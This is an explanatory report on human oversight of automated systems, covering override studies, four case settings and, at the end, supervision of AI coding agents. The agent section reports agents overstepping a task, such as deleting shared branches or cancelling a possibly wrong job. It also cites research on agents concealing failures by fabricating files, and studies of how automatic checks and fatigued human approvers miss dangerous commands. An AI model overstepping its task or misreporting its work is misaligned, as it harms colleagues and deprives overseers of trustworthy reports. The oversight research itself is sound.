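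These drivers were probably taking over because the gap was shrinking, so the figures don't show that taking over made things worse. Nor does a falling time to collision always mean that the driver is braking too gently. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, the time to collision changes at the rate

$$-1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. If braking reduces the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second, the driver will avoid the crash with 15 metres to spare. Yet the time to collision still falls at first, because initially it can rise only if braking reduces the closing speed by more than 2.5 metres per second every second. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and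 three-quarters within 5. Even a successful intervention can therefore include a short period of greater danger, and any automatic protection that switches off with the assistance would be unavailable during that period.

The same problem arises more slowly in a hospital. If the head CT tool sorts scans by urgency, halting it returns them to their order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed may wait behind ten patients without one. A faulty tool can be better than none. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of bleeds on their own, 5% when the tool works properly and 8% with its current fault. Halting it would lead to more missed bleeds, unless the hospital could bring in extra readers. Switching off only the faulty function might be better.

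Halting the tool doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has been failing since Tuesday and the clinical lead stops it on Friday, someone still has to reread the scans from those days. A hospital needs a plan for who takes over the work after a halt, which past cases to check and who may restart the tool. It should also practise the plan, since staff who have always had the tool may be slow without it.

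### How often professionals override

Override rates vary widely. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on how clinical AI could learn from overrides, cites reviews in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

 

A high override rate isn't necessarily bad. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices, found that prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings about drug interactions. It also reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode the most warnings and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

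A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman will suffer further violence, and officers may overrule it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officers accept its risk scores about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same figure from a 2014 study, so the figure may be quite old. Officers could be accepting the scores because the scores are good or because they aren't checking them.

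To find out whether overrides help, researchers have to compare actual outcomes with what would have happened without the overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) made this comparison for 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in an American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

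Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges released people whom strict ones would have detained, so the researchers could estimate these outcomes. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates a judge's skill at predicting misconduct from a preference for leniency.

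On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, none of which the algorithm considered, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

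The weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing that someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released fewer of the defendants they saw next. The drop reached about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Doctors can make a similar mistake. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 images of the ear, first alone and three months later with advice from an AI that was right about 95% of them. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. In the 104 of these where they rejected the AI's advice, 31.7% of their final diagnoses were correct, compared with 95.9% where they accepted it.

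The professors rejected 34% of the AI's conflicting advice and the senior residents 16%. With the AI's help, the professors were 89.7% accurate and the senior residents 93.8%, although the professors had been clearly more accurate without it. The test probably favoured the AI, since Yi and colleagues used only images on which two specialists had agreed. An expert's override may be more useful on the difficult images that the study left out.

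Overrides by parole officers in Georgia seem to have done some good. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied how closely officers supervised people after prison. Among 8,352 cases near the algorithm's cut-off scores, officers chose stricter supervision than it recommended in 15% and more lenient supervision in 11%. Using the random assignment of officers, the researchers found that stricter overrides reduced reoffending, while lenient ones had no significant effect on it and saved staff time. But closer supervision might have reduced reoffending whoever received it, so the result doesn't prove that officers were good at spotting people the algorithm had misjudged.

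### Fewer options and less responsibility

If most people override badly, designers may want to remove the worst options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They recruited 274 people online to watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten problems, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of the actions offered or reject them all.

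All participants saw six actions, but for some, a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. In each of the first nine situations, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more. They also felt that they had less influence on the crash and knew less about the situation. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference to how responsible they felt, so designers may be able to remove many bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility.

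The safety results were less encouraging. Participants with one option chose more accurately and faster than the others, but those with two did no better than those with six. Presumably the AI had removed actions that few people would have chosen anyway, leaving participants with two options to make the difficult choice. Participants with one option did better because the experiment was designed so that this option was always correct until the last round. If an AI sometimes removed the right action, the same restriction would force people to act on its mistakes.

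Participants could still reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them all wouldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues regard this as a pseudo-choice and argue that it shouldn't count as oversight. The experiment measured how responsible people felt in a simulation, which may differ from how responsible they were or would feel after a real crash. Still, participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible. An organisation that leaves its overseers a single option therefore needs to decide beforehand who will answer for the result.

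## How the activities differ in diagnosis, hiring, air traffic control and insulin delivery

An overseer's choices, and the time she has to make them, depend heavily on the setting. The appendices to Gaube and colleagues' framework cover four settings: reading CT scans of the head, scoring recorded job interviews, controlling air traffic, and delivering insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes.

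| Setting and overseer | Main cues | Time available | Main activity | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: radiologist | The tool's flags and scores, compared with the scan and the patient's history | Minutes to hours | Detecting inaccurate outputs | Override the tool, ask a colleague, alert the clinical team |
| Diagnosis: safety staff | Alert rates, overrides, processing times | Weeks | Recognising failures | Restrict, suspend or retrain the tool |
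| Hiring: hiring manager | Sound quality, transcription errors, accents | Days, but little for each applicant | Detecting inaccurate outputs | Ignore the score and judge the interview herself |
| Hiring: technicians | Differences in scores between groups | Weeks | Judging fairness | Warn the others, stop the system |
| Hiring: compliance staff | Problems that the others report | Days to weeks | Judging fairness | Stop the system, propose a remedy |
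| Air traffic control: controller | Conflict alerts, radar, flight strips, pilots | Seconds to minutes | Monitoring and intervening | Reroute aircraft, override or switch off a function |
| Air traffic control: supervisor | Traffic and workload across sectors | Minutes to hours | Monitoring | Merge or split sectors, call technical staff |
| Insulin: patient or parent | Glucose trends, alarms, shakiness or sweating | Minutes to hours, day and night | Recognising failures and intervening | Test blood, change a dose, switch to manual |
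| Insulin: clinic | Months of glucose data | About three months between reviews | Monitoring | Change the settings, retrain the patient |

Gaube and colleagues don't rank the six activities or set deadlines for them, so the columns on time and main activity are partly interpretation. Their four cases barely cover malicious manipulation, although an applicant could send someone else's answers and an attacker could interfere with the wireless link to an insulin pump.

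### The template behind the cases

Each case follows a template for documenting oversight. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. It then describes the oversight layer by layer, covering what the overseers monitor and how often, how they assess risk, how they decide, and how they intervene. It can leave out whatever doesn't apply. The insulin case, for example, has no compliance layer.

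Small teams of the framework's co-authors filled in the template for fields they knew. Gaube and colleagues report that the exercise clarified who was responsible for what. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other.

It is useful to find that out on paper, but Gaube and colleagues have not shown that the template reduces harm. Only its designers have tried it, and they did not measure outcomes such as missed bleeds or unfair rejections. A hospital that completes the template will know who should notice drift, but it will still need to check whether that person actually notices it.

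### Diagnosis

The radiologist in the head CT case compares the tool's output with the scan, earlier images and what she knows about the patient. Gaube and colleagues list automation bias and alert fatigue among the risks she faces.

Radiologists seem more inclined to dismiss an AI bleed detector than to follow it blindly. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who used a commercial detector while reading scans remotely. Half said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it didn't. Four said they looked less carefully after the tool reported no bleed, but this is weak evidence because people may not notice their own automation bias or may not want to admit it. A third felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, so some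 may worry after doing so.

Their distrust may be reasonable. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues ran a different commercial tool on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva and hid its results from the doctors. The tool found 84% of the 331 bleeds, and the residents (doctors training in radiology) found 96.4%. The residents found 47 of the 53 bleeds the tool missed. The tool flagged six of the 12 bleeds the residents missed, but it also wrongly flagged 101 scans. If a resident had called a scan clear and then seen a flag, the flag would have been right only about 6% of the time.

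Six extra bleeds in three months would still be worth finding. The doctors never saw the flags, so the study can't show whether they would have looked again carefully enough to find those six among a hundred false alarms. At this hospital, a senior radiologist checked every report anyway and found all 12, so the flags might mainly have saved time.

The time a radiologist has varies widely. In *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025), which covers 2,167 patients, the report came 35 minutes after the scan on average, with a range of three minutes to five hours. The AI tool took three minutes on average, so the radiologist could finish a quick case before the tool does. Several radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey complained of late results, and one feared that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me".

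False flags take time too. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which false flags lengthened the median reading time by 74 seconds. At that rate, Geneva's 101 false flags would have added about two hours of reading over three months. The total is small, so radiologists' irritation probably has more to do with interruptions and self-doubt. In the survey, 20 of the 65 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions.

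The safety officer looks for different things, and some of her best cues are simple. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms, none of which detects bleeding. Staff receive a weekly email that lists how often each algorithm ran. For two algorithms, the number fell to zero. In one case, the algorithm was fine, but someone had changed the label that the scanner gave to a series of images, and the routing software no longer recognised it. Before the clinic began systematic monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such problems when radiologists complained about missing results.

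Another problem became clear only when staff looked at many cases together. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and specialists then had to do the work from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures one by one, and each looked unique. At the annual review, Cook and colleagues found that most of the failures involved a new type of scanner. They then found that the cause was the large images and thin slices the scanner often produced. The clinic stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

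Most hospitals probably don't have all the dashboards and case-replay tools in Gaube and colleagues' template, which is closer to a plan for a well-equipped department. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that monitoring was still at an early stage. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiology reports by hand, after the fact. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* also describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive.

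### Hiring

In the hiring case, applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants gives each person a suitability score from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite.

She also oversees the system for each applicant, mostly by checking whether the software understood the person. A warning tool alerts her to poor sound and transcription errors, and she listens for accents or dialects that may have confused the software. If she doubts a score, she can ignore it and judge the interview herself.

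Engineers usually measure transcription errors by the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, $D$ the number it dropped, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number the person said. If an applicant says 200 words and the software replaces 12, drops 5 and adds 3, the error rate is 10%. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* cites Microsoft guidance that a rate of 5–10% is good and 20% is acceptable.

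This cue has two weaknesses. Calculating the rate requires a correct transcript, and a manager who had one wouldn't need the software's. Her warning tool can therefore only estimate the rate, perhaps from the software's confidence score for each word. The rate also counts every word equally, so dropping the "not" from "I would not do that again" raises it no more than dropping an "um".

A high transcription error rate may also be weak evidence that the scores are unfair to a group. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) transcribed two sets of mock video interviews (1,014 and 414) with four automatic methods and one human method, then trained models to score the transcripts. The commercial transcription services were biased in nearly all the comparisons by first language, race and sex, but this did not lead to meaningful bias in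 the interview scores. Langer also co-wrote the 2026 framework, whose hiring case treats poor transcription as a main source of discrimination.

The warning tool may still be useful, because an average over hundreds of interviews can hide one applicant whose answers came out as nonsense. Hickman and colleagues also measured bias by comparing the models' scores with existing scores, so they would not have counted any unfairness already in the existing scores as bias.

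If the manager ignores the score but watches the recording with automatic subtitles, the same transcription errors can still affect her judgment. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that subtitle errors lowered people's evaluations of both the speaker and the content. Viewers may blame the speaker for the software's mistakes. To judge the interview independently, she should therefore turn the subtitles off.

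Technicians watch a dashboard of fairness measures for shifts in scores between groups. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness problem under the standard their organisation has chosen. Both can stop the system, whereas the manager can only set aside its score for one applicant.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) shows why someone has to look at the totals across many searches. The study covered 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters could start from a list of candidates an AI system recommended, or skip it and search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by comparing how often equally qualified women and men made it onto the lists. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone, and recruiters who looked at the AI's list before searching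 produced the fairest.

This is encouraging evidence for combining people and AI, but recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly by how difficult the job seemed. The jobs in the two groups may therefore have differed in ways that affected fairness. The portal also hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so those who produced fairer lists could not see what Kaya and Bogers were measuring and would not have been able to tell if their lists had become less fair.

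Compliance staff may also lack information when a system is built around another company's AI model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on one such system, which used a general-purpose model for recruitment. Human resources staff would make the final decision, as in Gaube and colleagues' case. But the company that builds the recruitment system may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's supplier, and the employer may then struggle to oversee the system. A compliance officer could see that one group scores lower but be unable to find out why.

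### Air traffic control

The accounts of air traffic control and insulin delivery below come almost entirely from Gaube and colleagues' own description, so they are less certain than those of diagnosis and hiring.

Each team of controllers is responsible for one sector of airspace. AI tools forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict each aircraft's path, warn of possible collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. A controller compares these outputs with the radar, with what pilots and ground staff tell her, and with flight strips, slips that record each flight's details. She can accept a recommendation, adjust it, use her own solution, check with a pilot or supervisor, or temporarily switch off a function.

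Gaube and colleagues treat overseeing as part of controlling, and count every decision to accept or override a recommendation as oversight. Baum and Laux would probably object. A controller is in the loop if an aircraft changes course only when she gives the instruction, but by their test a required step is not oversight in itself. The disagreement matters in practice because a controller busy directing aircraft may have little attention left to notice whether the tool is getting worse.

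The air traffic controller's supervisor is less involved in individual flights, but watches traffic and workload across several sectors and can merge quiet ones or split busy ones. Gaube and colleagues warn that the division of responsibilities between controller and supervisor may be unclear, and that heavy workloads can make oversight fail.

Aircraft can't stop in mid-air while people decide what to do. Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at 800 km/h each and have to stay at least 9 km apart. If an alert sounds when they are 54 km apart, they will be too close in about 100 seconds. In that time, the controller has to notice the alert, judge whether it is real, check the tool's proposed solution, choose an instruction and give it, and the pilot has to carry it out. The controller has to check the solution because moving an aircraft out of one conflict can put it into another. A traffic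 forecast for the next half hour leaves far more time for checking, so the time available varies even among the tools one controller uses.

Small errors also matter more in air traffic control than in hiring. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* cites a study of speech recognition for Chinese air traffic control that describes a 3% character error rate as intolerable. Most of the errors were in numbers. If errors were independent, a 20-character instruction would have a 46% chance of containing at least one. A wrong digit could change the altitude in an instruction, which is more serious than recording an interviewee's eight years of experience as five.

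Much of the protection therefore has to be in place beforehand. Control centres log everything controllers do and say, so engineers can replay an incident and trace why a prediction was wrong. The centres often test a change in simulation for several weeks without an incident before using it. Many also keep a basic backup system that does just enough to let every aircraft land.

### Insulin delivery

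People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to control their blood glucose. In an automated system, a sensor measures glucose continuously and an algorithm adjusts the pump's steady supply of insulin. The user still has to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal and approve the extra dose. Too much insulin can cause seizures or loss of consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

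In insulin delivery, the overseer is usually the patient, and sometimes a parent or a school nurse. The overseer watches the glucose trend and the "insulin on board", an estimate of how much of the insulin already given is still working. A patient can also feel shaky or sweaty, which the sensor can't detect. If her symptoms don't match the sensor reading, she can prick her finger and test the blood directly, a quick and independent check of a kind that few overseers of AI have.

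A person using automated insulin delivery no longer notices mild symptoms once she falls asleep. She has to rely on an alarm, which depends on the same sensor as the algorithm. If the sensor reads too high, the algorithm may give her too much insulin while the alarm stays silent. Pressure on the sensor can also make it read too low, which can set off a false alarm and wake her. After enough false alarms, she may ignore a real one. A parent overseeing a child's insulin delivery can't feel the child's symptoms even when both are awake.

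Stopping the pump doesn't remove insulin that is already in the body. Suppose a patient's glucose is 7 mmol/L, each unit of insulin lowers it by 2, and two units are still active. If she stops the pump at once and nothing else changes, her glucose will still fall to 3, which is dangerously low, so she also has to eat or drink something sugary. If she leaves the pump off for too long, she risks ketoacidosis.

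Clinicians review the accumulated data about every three months. They look for repeated problems, such as high glucose after meals, and change the settings. Manufacturers look for faults that affect many users and release software updates.

The patient doesn't quite fit Gaube and colleagues' own definition of an overseer, which requires someone to assign and train the person. A clinic comes close to doing this when it prescribes the device and teaches her to use it. However, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on the 2025 seminar where the framework began, that the EU's AI Act doesn't require private end-users to carry out human oversight. The patient does the work anyway because her health depends on it.

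### What accounts for the differences

An organisation has to settle more in advance when its staff have less time to act. A controller with 100 seconds can't consult a committee, so she needs practised procedures and the authority to act alone. A hiring manager can usually wait a day to decide, but she may still have little time for each applicant. If 300 people each record 20 minutes of answers, watching them all takes 100 hours. She will probably watch only the recordings that the warning tool flags, and miss any applicant whose score is wrong for a reason the tool doesn't measure.

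People have more time to find a mistake when they can still undo it. A radiologist can correct a report the next morning if nobody has acted on it, but not after a surgeon has operated. An employer can call back a rejected applicant until someone else has the job. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that the seminar's group on hiring had trouble defining a "safe state" for systems that don't work in real time. Stopping the software prevents new unfair scores, but the people it has already rejected stay rejected until someone reviews their files.

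Overseers also differ in whether they can learn if they or the system was right. The patient receiving insulin can check with a finger-prick blood test. A controller who reroutes two aircraft after an alert will never see whether they would have come too close, although a simulation may give her a good idea. The employer in the hiring case can follow the performance of the people it hires, but it learns nothing about those it turned away. Jobindex knows even less, because it never finds out who gets hired, and 71% of the candidates its recruiters contacted did not respond.

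In radiology, the correct answers seem firmer, but they often come from the radiologists themselves. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) explains that checking old scans by hand takes too much time and expertise, so hospitals treat the final report as the truth. These reports can be wrong. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI tools assessed 3,902 examinations, and a further review of every disputed or positive case confirmed 176 bleeds. Both radiologists had missed eight of these, each flagged by at least one tool. A hospital that took the radiologists' readings as the truth would have counted those eight correct flags as false alarms. The 3,517 examinations that both radiologists and all three tools called negative received no further review, so nobody knows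 how many bleeds they all missed.

Who can notice a harm depends on whether it shows in a single case or only in totals. A controller can see when two aircraft come too close. A hiring manager can do her part perfectly and never see a bias against a group, because it shows only across many applicants. Diagnosis involves both kinds of harm, so a hospital needs both the radiologist and the safety officer. Insulin delivery is unusual because one person produces enough data to reveal a pattern. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces nearly 26,000 between quarterly reviews, so a clinic can find a recurring problem without comparing the patient with anyone else.

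In all four settings, the person who oversees individual outputs also uses them. She therefore knows things a separate inspector would not, such as how the patient looked or what the pilot said. But she is also less detached from the work and has less time for checking. The insulin user has the strongest motive to catch a mistake, because she is the one it would harm, but she never gets a break from overseeing.

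Removing the user also removes the checks they made while working. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting software report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals currently check AI partly by comparing its results with radiologists' reports, which they can't do once radiologists stop writing those reports. The article suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. The sample would have to be large if the software's errors are rare.

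## Overseeing AI agents that carry out long tasks

An AI agent runs commands, edits files and sends messages by itself, one after another, and each action can have effects before anyone has judged it. By contrast, a radiologist who checks a bleeding score reviews one output, and nothing happens to the patient until somebody acts on it. An agent's small risks also add up over a long run. If each action has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing damage, independently of the others, a run of 200 actions has an 18% chance of causing damage.

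The overseer of an agent is often the person who gave it the task. Take a hospital programmer who looks after the software that sends scans to the head CT tool. A new scanner labels its images differently, so the software ignores them. She asks a coding agent to fix this, test the fix and clean up old branches, which are separate versions of the code where people try out changes. Her oversight has four steps:

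| Step | What she sees | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Her own instructions, the agent's plan, the permission settings | Intervening in advance |
| Approving actions | One command at a time, with a request to allow it | Detecting inaccurate outputs, spotting manipulation, intervening by refusing |
| Watching and interrupting | A fast-moving list of actions, test results and the agent's explanations | Monitoring, recognising failures, intervening |
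| Reviewing the finished work | The changed lines of code, the test results, the agent's summary | Detecting inaccurate outputs, and recognising failures if she also reads the log |

"Inaccurate" has a wider meaning here than it does for a bleeding score, because it also covers a command that works perfectly but that she never authorised. None of the four steps shows whether the result is fair. To find out whether the new software delayed scans from one clinic, she would need waiting times for each clinic, collected after the software went into use.

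### Setting limits

The programmer first decides what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of permission for the company's coding agent. The agent may read and search files freely. It may also edit files in the project folder, where version control software keeps the old copies. Most other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, must pass an automatic check.

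The wording of a task also limits what an agent may do, but vague wording leaves those limits unclear. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

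People seem to think harder when they review an agent's plan than when they review its later actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Some of the plan rejections must reflect taste, since a programmer may turn down a safe plan because she prefers another design.

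Users are much less careful with standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but even in the second case, almost a quarter of users let the agent run nearly any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

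### Approving actions

An agent that asks before each action can send its user dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. They may still be reading the requests, because if 999 in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Someone has to plant a dangerous request to find out whether users are still reading.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and did not know what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The company's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), and testers caught just six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

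The study did not report a false-alarm rate. If the testers refused harmless commands about 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests in general, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. That would mean they had some ability to recognise danger but needed very strong evidence before refusing anything.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of them early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to what they approve, though we can't tell from the figures whether testers stopped reading or came to expect that every request was safe. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got past 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

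Anthropic sells the product that outperformed the testers. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Asking for more approvals can therefore make a run less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, using scored agent actions and no human participants. A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures shows how this could happen. If an agent makes 100 requests, one of them dangerous, and the programmer catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that, she has an 11% chance of catching the dangerous one. If a filter passes her only the 20 riskiest-looking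 requests, and the dangerous one is among them nine times in ten, her chance rises to about 15%, which is still low, but she reviews only a fifth as many requests.

Coding tools have moved toward automatic checks of agents' actions. Cursor reports that its check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats that use it interrupt the user at all. In August 2026, Anthropic began making its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

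### Watching and interrupting

Once the programmer stops approving every action, she can still watch the agent and interrupt it. People who use Claude Code a lot tend to work this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

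Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. That seems plausible, but a count of interruptions doesn't show whether they came in time or at the right moments. Many interruptions had little to do with risk. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and users already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. People who go on to use an agent 750 times may have differed from other users from the start.

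An AI agent's work is easy to watch when a turn is short, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. People were also less involved in harder tasks on Anthropic's service for outside developers, where 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications without access to any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

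A programmer who does keep watching has to follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, changes to its plan and messages between its parts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that she may be unable to find the answer to a simple question, such as why the agent changed course.

The agent can also stop and ask her a question. Claude Code asks its users questions over twice as often in the hardest tasks as in the simplest, and more often than they interrupt it. In about 35% of its stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval or confirmation. These questions reach the programmer even when she has turned to other work. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may see no reason to ask, as with the user who wanted a job cancelled, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

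### Reviewing the finished work

Sometimes the programmer sees none of the agent's work until it finishes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests (proposed code changes) after it had run until 5 a.m.

A pull request shows the old and new lines of code side by side, which helps the programmer catch ordinary mistakes. It doesn't show what the agent did outside the code. If the agent deleted a colleague's branch or uploaded a file to a public site, the programmer will find out only from the log of its actions or from the colleague. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the log. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, and recommend comparing summaries with the raw log.

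Reviewers take shortcuts here too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the hospital, the tests may have been written before the new scanner arrived, so the software could pass them all while still ignoring the scanner's images.

The amount to review is growing. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, so reviewers with no extra time can spend a fifth less time on each one. Reviewers who check only at the end also can't undo every problem they find. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is still about four in a run of 500 typical actions, and these are the actions most worth pausing the agent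 to approve.

### Whether the work wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight depends on, and they describe three ways this could happen. First, the user has to pursue her own goal while overseeing the agent, and constant requests for approval tire her. Second, because the agent does the work, she gets less practice and gradually loses the skill she needs to judge it, a point that extends Bainbridge's argument about process plants. Third, companies may train agents on people's approvals. If tired users approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, training could favour such plans, and users would review the next ones even less carefully.

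Evidence for the first is now strong, since Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands and caught fewer as sessions went on. The second has much less direct support. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. Neither shows that people who oversee agents for months become worse at catching errors. To test that, researchers would have to give the same people planted faults repeatedly and compare them with programmers who work without agents. Experienced users also interrupt agents more often, which fits badly with the idea that people simply become passive, though it doesn't show that they interrupt well.

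The third is a hypothesis about how training could go wrong. A company could test it by having an independent reviewer check whether the plans that users approve fastest contain more errors than other plans.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is under way. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but they may still adapt.

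Some of their remedies add friction, such as asking the user to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption behind her approval. But the physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing an AI's advice did no better for it, and every extra question uses up attention. Other remedies save attention by limiting approvals to decisions that need human judgment, or by letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and show it all at once. The results of the approval experiment support this second group, with friction kept for the few actions that nobody can undo.

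### Moving judgment ahead of the run

If people judge badly during a run, they could do more of the judging beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea, building on the in-advance oversight that Baum and Laux described. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it writes a "normative agenda", which sets out rules, constraints and values, as well as the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects its logs and justifications and revises the agenda for the next run.

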